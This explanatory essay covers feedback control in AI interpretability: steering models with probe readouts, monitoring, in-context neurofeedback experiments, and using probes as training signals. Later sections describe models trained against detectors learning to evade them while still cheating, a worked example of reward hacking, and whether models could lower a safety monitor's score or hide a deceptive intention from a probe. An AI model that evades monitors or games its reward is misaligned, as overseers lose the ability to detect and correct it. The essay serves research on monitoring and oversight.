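A readout that a controller holds steady also stops correlating with the things that affect it. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, the economist Milton Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to that in the same room with a fairly good one. The Federal Reserve kept money growth to 3.2% a year while money was changing hands faster and faster, then raised it to 7.5% when this trend reversed, and inflation stayed low throughout. Someone who compared only money growth and inflation might have concluded that they were unrelated, although Friedman thought that money growth largely determined inflation.

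Friedman was praising the central bank, but *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes another economist, Nick Rowe, who drew the statistical lesson. In a house with a good thermostat, the amount of oil burned should have a strong negative correlation with the outdoor temperature but none with the indoor temperature. An observer who didn't know about the thermostat might decide that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

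Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, tested this with a simulated integral controller:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

With the setpoint R fixed and an outside disturbance D varying at random, the correlation between the controlled quantity P and the controller's output O was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D affects O only through P.

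The correlation is near zero because the error R − P is proportional to the output's rate of change, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long period. Collecting more data therefore doesn't help. Kennaway argues that any method of inferring causes that assumes a cause must correlate with its effect will fail on control systems.

In a language model, P could be the projection on some direction, O the steering strength and D the prompt's own influence on the projection. In the logs of a well-tuned loop, the projection would barely vary and would predict nothing about the replies, so a researcher might discard a good probe. Steering would be strongest on the worst prompts, so it could be mistaken for the cause of the problem it was correcting.

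But the same correlation makes the steering strength, O, useful for monitoring the disturbance, D. In the simulation, O is almost exactly −D. Operators should therefore record O as well as the corrected readout, although O still includes the probe's errors.

### Estimating the effect of steering from a loop's records

Operators may also want to know how much a given amount of steering changes a readout, for example to choose a gain. Suppose that one unit of steering raises the readout by 1, and that a proportional controller applies −2 times the readout. With y for the readout, u for the steering and v for the prompt's influence,

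y = u + v

u = −2y

A prompt with v = 3 gives a readout of 1 and steering of −2. A prompt with v = −6 gives a readout of −2 and steering of 4. Plotted against steering, all readouts from this loop fall on a line with a slope of −0.5, although the true effect of steering is +1. The slope depends only on the controller's gain, so it would be the same for any network.

Closed-loop identification is the control engineering term for working out how a system responds from such records. It is hard because the input correlates with earlier noise, which biases many standard methods, and because the data may contain too little information to determine a unique answer (Enqvist, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*). *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) discusses how a better noise model can avoid the bias.

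Another solution is to add a known random signal d to the steering, so that u = −2y + d. Raising d by 1 raises the readout by 1/3 and the total steering also by 1/3, because the controller cancels the rest. The ratio of the two changes is 1, the true effect. In statistical terms,

effect of steering = cov(y, d) / cov(u, d)

This works because d is unrelated to the prompts. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in the same way to remove the bias that feedback causes.

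*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a sufficiently varied signal makes a broad class of linear systems identifiable. Its method also keeps the disturbance to the output within limits set by the user. Some loops need no added signal, because a complex or delayed controller makes the records informative enough. These results don't transfer directly to language models, which are nonlinear and respond differently in different contexts. An added signal would still give an unbiased estimate of the average effect of small steering changes, but that average might not describe the effect on any particular prompt well.

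A controller's own errors can supply the randomness needed to estimate its effects. In an exercise in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a homeowner checks the temperature each morning and adjusts the heating or cooling with small random errors. Indoor and outdoor temperature become uncorrelated, but a regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and the setting recovers the true effect of each. The regression requires a record of the outdoor temperature, and the nearest equivalent in a network is a reading taken before the edit.

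### False alarms that leave no trace

Once a gate fires, operators can't see what the model would have written without steering. Suppose an unsteered model would answer 100 of 1,000 prompts harmfully. The gate fires on 80 of these and on 90 of the other 900, and steering always prevents harm. The log then shows 170 interventions, all followed by harmless replies, and 20 harmful replies to the remaining 830 prompts. Operators can count the 20 misses, but they can't tell from the log how many of the 170 interventions were necessary.

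If the intervention is a refusal, a reviewer can find many of the mistakes by reading the prompts. Mistakes are harder to find when the intervention is subtler, because the reply looks normal whether or not the intervention was a mistake.

The gap in the records is more damaging if developers use them to retrain the probe. If they label each prompt by the reply that followed, no prompt with a high reading is labeled harmful, while 2.4% of those with low readings are. A probe trained on these labels would treat signs of danger as signs of safety. The gate would then stop firing on dangerous prompts, and the 80 harmful replies would return. Another round of retraining would restore the old gate.

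Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of problem, in which predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data produced by its own use. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the training objective is well behaved. The gate in the example violates the first condition, because a successful safety intervention makes outcomes depend strongly on the prediction. It also has no stable version, since retraining on data collected with the gate on would remove it, and retraining on data collected with it off would restore it.

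Leaving the steered cases out of the training data would prevent the reversal, but it would also remove nearly every example with a high reading. Those examples determine whether the gate's threshold is right.

### A sensor used outside the conditions of its calibration

Developers train probes on natural hidden states, but a closed loop may apply them to edited ones. Suppose that two entries of the hidden state are always equal in an unedited network, and that a probe reads their average. The probe is accurate on natural states only because the two entries move together. An edit that changes only the first entry has to lower it by 2 to lower the reading by 1. The behaviour then changes twice as much as the reading indicates if later layers use the first entry, and doesn't change at all if they use the second.

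Medical devices offer a close parallel. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) describes implants that treat chronic pain by stimulating nerve fibres in the spinal cord. The cord moves when the patient coughs or changes posture, so a fixed pulse activates more fibres at some moments than at others. Newer devices record the combined electrical response of the activated fibres after each pulse and adjust the next pulse to keep that response constant.

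A constant signal doesn't guarantee constant nerve activation, because the signal also depends on the distance between the spinal cord and the sensor. Suppose the signal is proportional to the number of active fibres divided by that distance. If the cord moves 25% further away, the signal from the same fibres falls by 20%. The controller then increases stimulation until the signal recovers, which requires activating 25% more fibres. Marks and colleagues note that patients may feel the stimulation change when they shift posture, even though the recorded signal stays the same.

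Constant activation doesn't guarantee pain relief either. The signal isn't a known marker of pain, and some patients get relief from stimulation too weak to produce the signal consistently. Steering a network raises the same two problems, since the probe's score may not track the internal property, and the property may not determine the behaviour.

The devices are still useful, because activation varies much more with posture when the stimulation is fixed. A loop with an imperfect readout can likewise work better than open-loop steering. But the readout will tend to overstate the improvement, because it misses any variation it cannot measure.

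Developers could retrain the probe on steered states, labelling each state with the behaviour that follows. This would recalibrate the probe for only one controller at one steering strength, and changing either could make the new calibration wrong. Strong steering makes the problem worse because it can push hidden states far outside their natural range.

### Testing a reading by intervention, or keeping the monitor outside

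Bhalla and colleagues argue that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability and the right test of an interpretation. For example, if a feature represents references to Paris, increasing it should make the model write more about Paris. They judge the resulting text by whether the intended topic appears and whether the writing stays coherent. This avoids the circularity of using the same probe to make an edit and to measure whether it worked.

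Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of reading hidden states in four models, using open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". "Lens" methods, which use the model's output matrix to translate a hidden state into words, generally allowed more successful interventions than probes. They think this is partly because the probes had learned spurious correlations. Measuring accuracy on unedited states would not have revealed that weakness.

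A failed intervention doesn't show that a readout is wrong. Kirin's probes helped to judge answers, although steering along similar directions didn't reliably improve the answers. A successful intervention can also mislead, as when Shih and colleagues got the right answers from hidden states unlike any the network produces naturally. Bhalla and colleagues accept that edited states may be unnatural but consider the interventions principled because layers already work by adding to the residual stream.

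The opposing view is that a monitor should stay outside the loop, so that its readings don't affect the network's computation. A correction then can't cancel the monitor's score without fixing the underlying error. Operators can compare the monitor's alarms with what the model then did, and the error rates from testing should hold as long as the inputs stay similar. A monitor used this way provides better evidence, but it can't prevent harm if its readings never lead to action.

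A monitor that triggers no interventions can also lose its independence if another loop steers the same model. The monitor then reads states that the steering has altered, and its errors may resemble those of the probe that controls the steering.

The two views conflict only when the same readout is used both to intervene on a model and as evidence about it. Developers can use interventions in experiments to find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, and keep a separate readout as evidence once the system is in use. If the score that drives the controller is also the evidence that the controller works, the objection to it is decisive.

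### Reading before writing

The easiest remedy is to record each reading before the edit. If the state has variance 1 and the readout's noise has variance 0.25, this reading still has a correlation of 0.89 with the network's unedited state. Operators can use these readings to estimate how often the network enters states that need correcting, but the readings give no evidence of whether the edits worked.

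Only the first edit in a run can be compared with an unedited baseline, because later readings include the effects of earlier edits. Operators can get cleaner readings by running the same tokens through an unsteered copy of the model, as Fan and colleagues did to predict the outcome of steering. This takes roughly as much compute as a second run, and the tokens still come from the steered model.

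### A second readout that nothing acts on

A second probe can measure what the correction left behind, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that it has the same error variance as the first, that the correlation between their errors is ρ, and that the controller has subtracted the first reading in full. The correlation between the second probe's reading and the true state is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

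With independent errors, this is 0.71, compared with 0.89 before the correction. It falls to 0.32 when ρ = 0.8, and when ρ = 1 the second probe provides no information.

A second probe that is too similar to the first also makes the loop look better than it is. After the correction, the true state has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case. The second reading has a standard deviation of 0.71 if the two probes' errors are independent, but only 0.32 if their correlation ρ is 0.8. Two probes trained on the same examples at neighbouring layers probably make similar errors, so developers should train the second on different data, and preferably with a different method. They can estimate ρ on labelled natural states before switching the loop on.

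The second readout should normally come from a later layer than the edit. Marks and colleagues distinguish "reactive" signals, which stimulation is expected to change, from "predictive" signals such as posture, which it is not expected to change. Within a single forward pass, a probe at a layer earlier than the steered one is like a predictive signal. The edit can't affect it, so it remains reliable but can't show whether the edit worked.

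A second readout can easily lose its independence during development. If a team tries 20 controllers and keeps the one that scores best on the second readout, it has acted on that readout too. The winning controller may have reduced the property, or it may score well only because of errors in the second readout. The team would then need a third readout, or a test of behaviour, to get an unbiased result.

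### Withholding interventions at random

If the software randomly skips some of the interventions its gate would trigger, the skipped cases show what the model does without them. In the example with 170 firings per 1,000 prompts, 47% of the skipped cases would produce harmful replies, and the rest would be false alarms. Skipping also tests the readout on states that the loop hasn't altered, where its correlation with behaviour should reappear if the probe works.

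To estimate the share of justified interventions to within about 5 percentage points, an operator needs around 400 cases in which the gate fires but the software skips the intervention. If the software skips 5% of firings, collecting these cases takes 8,000 firings, or about 47,000 prompts. In roughly 190 of the 400 cases, users would receive a harmful reply that the gate could have prevented.

With a language model, the operator can avoid most of this harm by giving users the steered reply and privately running the same prompt again without steering, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. The private run works best for single replies. In a long conversation, the user's next message would have depended on the unsteered reply if the user had seen it. An agent's actions might also have changed files or websites that the rerun can't safely touch.

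In either version, the software should randomise by whole reply or conversation rather than by single token. Skipping one token in a steered reply doesn't restore the unsteered model, because the cache still contains the effects of earlier steering.

If even a few unprotected replies would be unacceptable and private runs are impractical, operators can vary the steering strength slightly instead of turning steering off, much as Hu and colleagues keep their signals within limits. This can show whether somewhat more or less steering would help, but not how many interventions were unnecessary, because every run is steered.

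### Judging the loop by behaviour

A loop meant to change behaviour should be judged by a measure of behaviour that the controller doesn't use. Medical trials follow the same principle. Some implants for Parkinson's disease adjust their stimulation according to beta activity, a brain rhythm, but a trial reported by Marks and colleagues judged these devices by how many hours a day patients' symptoms were under control. One adaptive controller added 1.3 hours compared with constant stimulation, which could not have been established by showing that beta activity was well regulated.

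Behavioural measures also have errors. The judge in the RAPTOR study is a language model, and if developers tuned their steering to its scores, it would become another readout they act on. Measuring rare harms also requires large samples. If an unsteered model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies on average, 10,000 steered replies without an incident are only weak evidence that steering helps, because the unsteered model would have about a 37% chance of the same result.

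Behaviour is least informative when a probe is meant to detect something that the replies don't show, such as an intention to deceive later. If a loop steers against such a probe and the replies stay good, the loop may have removed the intention or only hidden it from the probe. Behavioural tests can distinguish these cases only if they include situations where the model would act on the intention.

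## Showing a model the readouts of its own hidden states

When a model receives a readout of its own hidden states as text, the model acts as the controller, and any correction has to come from how it responds to the readout. Researchers call this in-context neurofeedback, after experiments in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical human version, in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen and the experimenters don't explain how they calculate its size from brain activity.

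### A session step by step

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, a session begins with an instruction to reply with one sentence of 10 to 20 words and to make a score as high, or as low, as possible. Some sessions explain how the software computes the score, while others mention only a "hidden criterion". The first sentence is the same for every model. The software runs it through the model, takes the hidden state h of each token at a chosen layer, and for most readouts calculates

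average over tokens of cos(h − μ, v)

where μ is the average hidden state over 20,000 ordinary sentences and v is a fixed direction. For example, if v = (1, 0) and a two-token sentence gives h − μ = (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, and the average is 0.7. The software rescales this number so that a typical sentence scores 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles are 100 points apart. The next user message shows the rounded score, the model writes a new sentence, and the cycle repeats until turn 20.

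In one session, Qwen3.5-27B had to raise a score based on a direction with no obvious meaning. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model then wrote about an ancient library full of secrets, which scored 78, and about a mysterious glowing artefact, which scored 21. The last two sentences have similar fantasy themes, so their topic does not explain the difference.

The researchers deliberately made most of their 42 readouts hard to guess. Some used random directions, and others used the part of the hidden state that a separate language model could not reconstruct from the words. A third group measured how sharply the hidden state changes course from one token to the next. Only six came from probes for familiar properties (sentiment, morality and truthfulness).

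### Raising a score by choosing the right words

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues began this line of research with a simpler design in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They showed Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral acts, each labeled 0 or 1 according to where the model's hidden states fell along one direction. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. The model had one attempt, so it had to learn from the examples rather than from repeated feedback.

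When the model wrote its own sentence, its hidden states often moved as intended, most strongly along a direction trained to separate moral from immoral acts. The effect was much smaller when the software supplied a random sentence instead. Directions that accounted for little of the natural variation in hidden states were harder to control. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity.

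But a model can succeed at this task without access to its hidden states. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts and those labelled 0 describe cruel ones, a model that continues the pattern will write about a kind act, and those words will produce hidden states on the correct side. Supplying the sentence instead of letting the model write it doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Aoki and colleagues point out, the model may still be preparing to write about a kind act while it processes the supplied sentence.

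*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested a related task from the 2025 study, in which models predicted the label of a new sentence. For labels based on the main directions of variation, simple classifiers given only the input, before any layer had processed it, matched or beat the models. Singh and colleagues also trained the morality probe on randomly shuffled labels, which gave it an arbitrary direction, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. They argue that the control results are open to the same objection, since those results could reflect only the ordinary ability to control what one writes.

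*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the reporting task to conflicts between what a model had learned and a claim in its prompt, such as that France's capital is Rome. It also found that changing the internal state changed the model's report. Singh and colleagues again matched or beat the models with a classifier, which in this example would be given only "France" and "Rome". The causal result doesn't establish introspection either, because a model also relies on its hidden states when it judges the sentiment of a review, which isn't considered introspection.

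### Having another model write the sentences

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback* distinguishes three explanations for a score that moves as instructed:

- The model learns from the conversation which sentences score well.
- The model uses its own hidden states to choose sentences, which gives it information that no reader of the conversation has.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

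To distinguish a model's use of inside information from learning based on the scores alone, the experiment splits the task between a writer, which produces the sentences, and a subject, which processes them. The software computes the score from the subject's hidden states and shows it to the writer. An outside writer can learn from the scores but has no access to the subject's hidden states. If a model moves its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer would, the difference is evidence that it used inside information to choose its sentences.

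Five models each served as writer and subject, in all 25 combinations. Each session had a matching control session with random scores, which showed how far the readout drifted without useful feedback. From the 20 pairs of different models, the researchers estimated how skilled each writer was and how easy each subject's score was to move, both relative to the average. They added these two estimates to the average score change to predict how well each model should do when writing for itself. For example, suppose outside writers move scores by 4 points on average, one model writes 6 points better than average, and its own score is 1 point easier to move. The prediction is 11 points, so if the model moved its own score by 15, inside information could explain the other 4.

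By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models stayed within a point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than predicted. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that models use their own hidden states to choose sentences.

This comparison cannot rule out that a model changes how it processes sentences, because such a change would make its score easier to move for every writer. But this is unlikely to explain the large effects. When Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B were the writers, they failed to move any subject's score, including Gemma's and Qwen's. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed the sentences, their scores should have moved then too. Gemma and Qwen probably learned from the conversation what to write, even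 though the researchers had tried to make that difficult.

The prediction assumes that a writer's skill and a subject's susceptibility add together. If they multiply instead, the prediction could be too high for some models and too low for others. Only two models moved their own scores much, so the test could also have missed a small advantage.

### Keeping the sentence fixed

In a stricter test, the model must write the same sentence at every turn, so it can't succeed by choosing better words. Aoki and colleagues used this design to test whether a model can control a quantity to which it has "strict privileged access". They use this term to mean that the model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer can't reliably recover it from the model's input and output.

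Researchers told four Llama and Qwen models to maximise a score while repeating one sentence for 50 turns. A probe computed the score from the models' hidden states. In some sessions, a high probe output, such as one indicating positive sentiment, earned a high score. In others, a low output did, and in a third set the scores were random. The prompt never mentioned sentiment, so a reader of the conversation couldn't tell which internal property earned a high score.

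Aoki and colleagues ran 120 statistical tests, covering three kinds of probe, five depths, and both the probe's output and the model's own description of the sentence. In 45 of them, the result was significantly higher when the score rewarded a high output. Chance would produce about six such results at the usual 5% level, so the feedback probably had some effect. But the effects were all below half a standard deviation, and they clustered in one model, Qwen3-8B, and in the sentiment tests. The researchers conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

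Some of the significant sentiment results may not reflect control. In the sentiment tests that Aoki and colleagues plot, the probe's output tended to rise over the session whatever the feedback. Scores would therefore improve for a model rewarded for positive sentiment and worsen for one rewarded for negative sentiment. A conversation about succeeding is more cheerful than one about failing, and this difference alone could push the hidden states in the predicted direction.

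*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback* repeated the fixed-sentence test with ten models and its 42 less obvious readouts, most of which have no clear connection to mood. The software inserted the sentence at each of 30 turns, so the model generated no text. The researchers again subtracted the results of sessions with random scores, then compared the results under instructions to raise and to lower the score. If real feedback raised the readout by 3 points under the "raise" instruction and by 1 point under the "lower" instruction, the measured control would be 2 points. If the increase were 3 points under both, the measured control would be zero.

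Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4) showed control by turn 30. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The Qwen effects appeared within a few turns and persisted whether or not the instructions explained the score. The Gemma effect appeared only near the end, and only when the instructions explained the score. In the Qwen models, the readouts two-thirds of the way through the network changed most, while those a third of the way through barely changed.

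These effects are real but tiny. If the scores of ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points, so even the largest effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers acknowledge that random scores may affect a model differently depending on whether it has to raise or lower the score, which could distort the comparison. Nobody has traced how the displayed numbers change the way the model processes the sentence.

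### Other evidence of privileged access

Studies of whether models can report on themselves, rather than control themselves, have also had mixed results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether they had written a text at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models did no better than other models that read the same text.

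Training may help models describe their own computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models explained their own internal procedures better than other models did, including more capable ones. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict their own and each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The results may differ because examples of a model's behaviour could teach another model everything it needs to predict that behaviour, but not how the first model computes its answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is not universal or reliable.

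### Asking for a concept by name

Models change their hidden states much more when the instruction names what to represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and the difference was typically larger in the earlier, less capable models. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on the words the model wrote.

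This test is open-loop because the model receives an instruction but no scores. It measures how far an instruction can move a hidden state, whereas neurofeedback tests whether a model can find the right change from the scores alone.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, applied the test to 25 open models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used ten concrete concepts, such as bread, and six measures:

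- how much the concept strengthens on request
- how far it falls below its usual level when the instruction is not to think about it
- whether its strength follows a requested intensity from 1 to 4
- whether it appears in the requested part of the sentence
- whether it is present on every type of word
- whether it concentrates at a requested layer

Most models could strengthen a concept and adjust its intensity. Llama 3.1 8B raised the projection on a concept's direction by about 14 times its normal standard deviation across sentences. Telling a model not to think about a concept usually brought it back only to about the level it had without any instruction. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer.

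The overall score runs from 0 for no control to 1 for perfect control, and a weak result on any measure pulls it down. A model that was perfect on four measures but could not suppress a concept or choose a layer at all would score only 0.59. Llama 3.1 8B came first with 0.54, although it is one of the oldest and smallest models tested. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the accompanying post, notes that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The table compares older and newer models in six families. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, had the two lowest scores of all, 0.07 and 0.06.

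| Family | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 4 Scout 109B | 0.32 |
| GLM | 4.6V 106B | 0.47 | 5.2 744B | 0.27 |
| Gemma | 2 9B | 0.39 | 4 12B | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B | 0.34 | 3.6 27B | 0.14 |
| Olmo | 3 7B | 0.42 | 3.1 32B | 0.40 |
| Mistral Small | 3.1 24B | 0.38 | 4 119B | 0.40 |

This is weak evidence that control declines with each generation. The difference between the Olmo models is well within the margin of error, and the Qwen scores don't fall steadily, since three of the four Qwen 3.5 models scored higher than the older Qwen 2.5. Control also increased during the training of both Olmo models, from 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, though neither was trained for it. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may exercise control in subtler forms that their measures miss.

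A commenter on the post questions whether the benchmark measures control at all. To follow an instruction about bread, a model has to represent the instruction, perhaps as "topic: bread" or "avoid: bread", and the measured direction could pick up the first form but miss the second. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* (2026) also favours a simple explanation, suggesting that the instruction marks the concept as worth attending to, which wouldn't require the model to monitor itself. The paper found the difference between "think" and "don't think" in 14 models, including one with only 270 million parameters, with no clear trend by size.

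Benchmark scores don't predict success at neurofeedback. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two of the three models that showed control with a fixed sentence, have the third- and fifth-lowest benchmark scores. Qwen3.5-9B has the third-highest but showed no control with a fixed sentence. Holding a named concept in mind and discovering an unnamed direction from feedback scores seem to be different abilities, though the neurofeedback effects are so small that this comparison is only suggestive.

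### When the monitored model can see the score

A model that is shown its own readings and given an instruction that makes some readings better than others has information about the measurement and a reason to change it. An incentive can supply that reason without a direct order. Lindsey found that promising a model a reward for thinking about a word had much the same effect as asking it to think about the word. In deployment, a similar incentive could come from the task, or from training that changes the model's weights.

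Evidence is mixed on whether models can use such control to lower a monitor's score. Kowalski and colleagues found that models often can for simple, harmless concepts, but *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* and *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found no reliable ability to do so with safety monitors.

A model that learns which sentences score well complicates an experiment on self-access, but this learning may be what an operator wants. If a model is given a toxicity score and responds by writing less toxic text, the feedback has worked, whether or not the model had access to its hidden states. The danger is that the score improves while the text stays equally toxic.

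An operator could look for this by running the reply through a copy of the model that has seen neither the scores nor the instruction to change them. Suppose feedback lowers the toxicity score from 70 to 30. If the new reply also scores about 30 in the copy, the text has probably improved. If it scores 68, most of the change came from the conversation around the text. That wouldn't prove the model was controlling its score, because a long conversation can shift a readout by itself, as the drift in Aoki and colleagues' sessions shows. Another run with random scores would help to distinguish control from the effect of a long conversation.

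Ji-An and colleagues point out that in-context neurofeedback has an advantage over steering because the network produces every hidden state itself, which avoids pushing the states outside their natural range. This makes a probe's readings somewhat easier to trust. But in their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes moved its hidden states further along the morality direction than they went without instructions, so even unedited states can fall outside the range on which developers tested a probe.

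Operators who want a readout to remain independent evidence can withhold it from the model. They can also choose to measure something the model is less able to influence. Ji-An and colleagues recommend monitoring directions that models find hard to control, and Kowalski and colleagues suggest reading layers where instructions have little effect. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, control was concentrated in the second half of the network. A probe in the first half would be less affected by this control, but would also miss anything the network computes only in later layers.

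## Using readouts as a training signal

A loop that acts only at run time leaves the network's weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original behaviour. When a readout is instead part of the training loss or reward, training changes the weights to move the readout toward the desired value. These changes may improve the network's behaviour or only make the readout inaccurate.

### Through the loss or through the reward

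The most direct method adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + λ(w·h + b)

The gradient of the added term with respect to the hidden state h is λw, so every update pushes h in the direction that lowers the score fastest. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that training against a probe in this way will usually fail. A behaviour such as reward hacking probably depends on many parts of the network, but a linear probe reads only one direction. Gradient descent can rotate a representation away from that direction much faster than it can change the behaviour.

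In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several replies, the software scores them, and the optimiser makes the better ones more likely. For a reply y, the update is roughly proportional to

(R(y) − baseline) · ∇ log π(y)

where R(y) is the reward, π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the reply, and the baseline is the reward expected beforehand. A probe score inside R(y) is just a number here. No gradient passes through the probe, so the optimiser gets no directions for fooling it, but if some replies happen to fool it, they become more common.

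A readout can also supply the baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a linear probe on the model's hidden states to estimate the expected reward. This is less risky because the reward itself doesn't come from the readout.

### The objection to training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the standard objection to training on readouts in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

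In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique used to inspect that method. Developers use the inspection technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, so training on it destroys their most important warning. Mowshowitz also applies the rule to indirect uses, because developers who fix only the problems a monitor catches select for problems it misses, even though no gradient passes through the monitor.

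Experiments have confirmed that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch.

The objection leaves open how much of the pressure goes each way. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that an accurate probe used as a reward mostly favours better behaviour. If a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts and the probe misses 1 cheat in 20, about 17 attempts look honest, and on average fewer than one of them is a cheat. Nearly all the reinforcement therefore goes to honest work.

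That holds for the first update, but later ones also depend on how much reward each behaviour gets. Suppose the missed cheats are of a kind the probe never catches. In each round of training, honest attempts become 1.5 times as common and missed cheats twice as common, relative to caught cheats. Honest attempts gain less because they sometimes fail the task.

| Rounds of training | Honest | Cheats the probe catches | Cheats the probe misses |
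|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 53% | 1% | 47% |
| 20 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

The method halves total cheating over the first five rounds, but by round 20 nearly every attempt is a cheat and the probe flags almost none of them. If honest attempts earned as much reward as missed cheats, the missed cheats would never exceed 5%. The outcome therefore depends on how much reward good behaviour earns compared with undetected bad behaviour, as well as on the probe's initial accuracy.

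Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the readout has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well at a task. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the readout only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn.

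A probe that is accurate at first can still fail as a training signal. In a student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear probe identified correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.982, but adding the probe to the reward made performance collapse.

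### Goodfire's case for intentional design

The interpretability company Goodfire rejects a general ban. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes ordinary training as more like open-loop control, because developers choose data and objectives, train the model, and only then discover what it learned. Goodfire wants to close the loop by reading what the model would learn from each example and then choosing what it actually learns.

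In the essay's example, a model trained on many texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the training gradient into sparse-autoencoder features, multiplying each feature's activity by how closely its direction matches the gradient. This separates maths from pirate speech, so a developer could in principle keep only the maths.

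Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the training data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", which means changing what gradient descent favors instead of blocking one way of learning it. Goodfire's essay draws on several methods, including gradient routing, which limits chosen updates to chosen parts of a network.

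Ordinary training is already a feedback loop, since it measures the error in the model's output and uses gradient descent to reduce it. The contrast with open-loop control is therefore slightly overstated. Goodfire's proposal would add a sensor inside the network, so that training also responds to errors the sensor detects.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its own false claims

Goodfire's first demonstration is simpler than selective learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model to make fewer false factual claims (hallucinations). Checking claims by web search is reliable but slow, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample and trained four probes to reproduce its verdicts.

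One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. The remaining two probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores contribute to the reward.

The software passes the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applies the reward probes to the copy's hidden states, so the probes do not read the model being trained. The original model also rates the text for legibility and relevance, and the reward is the product of the probe, legibility and relevance scores. A correction with a probe score of 0.9 but a legibility of 0.2 would earn at most 0.18, so gibberish gains little even with a high probe score.

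Computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

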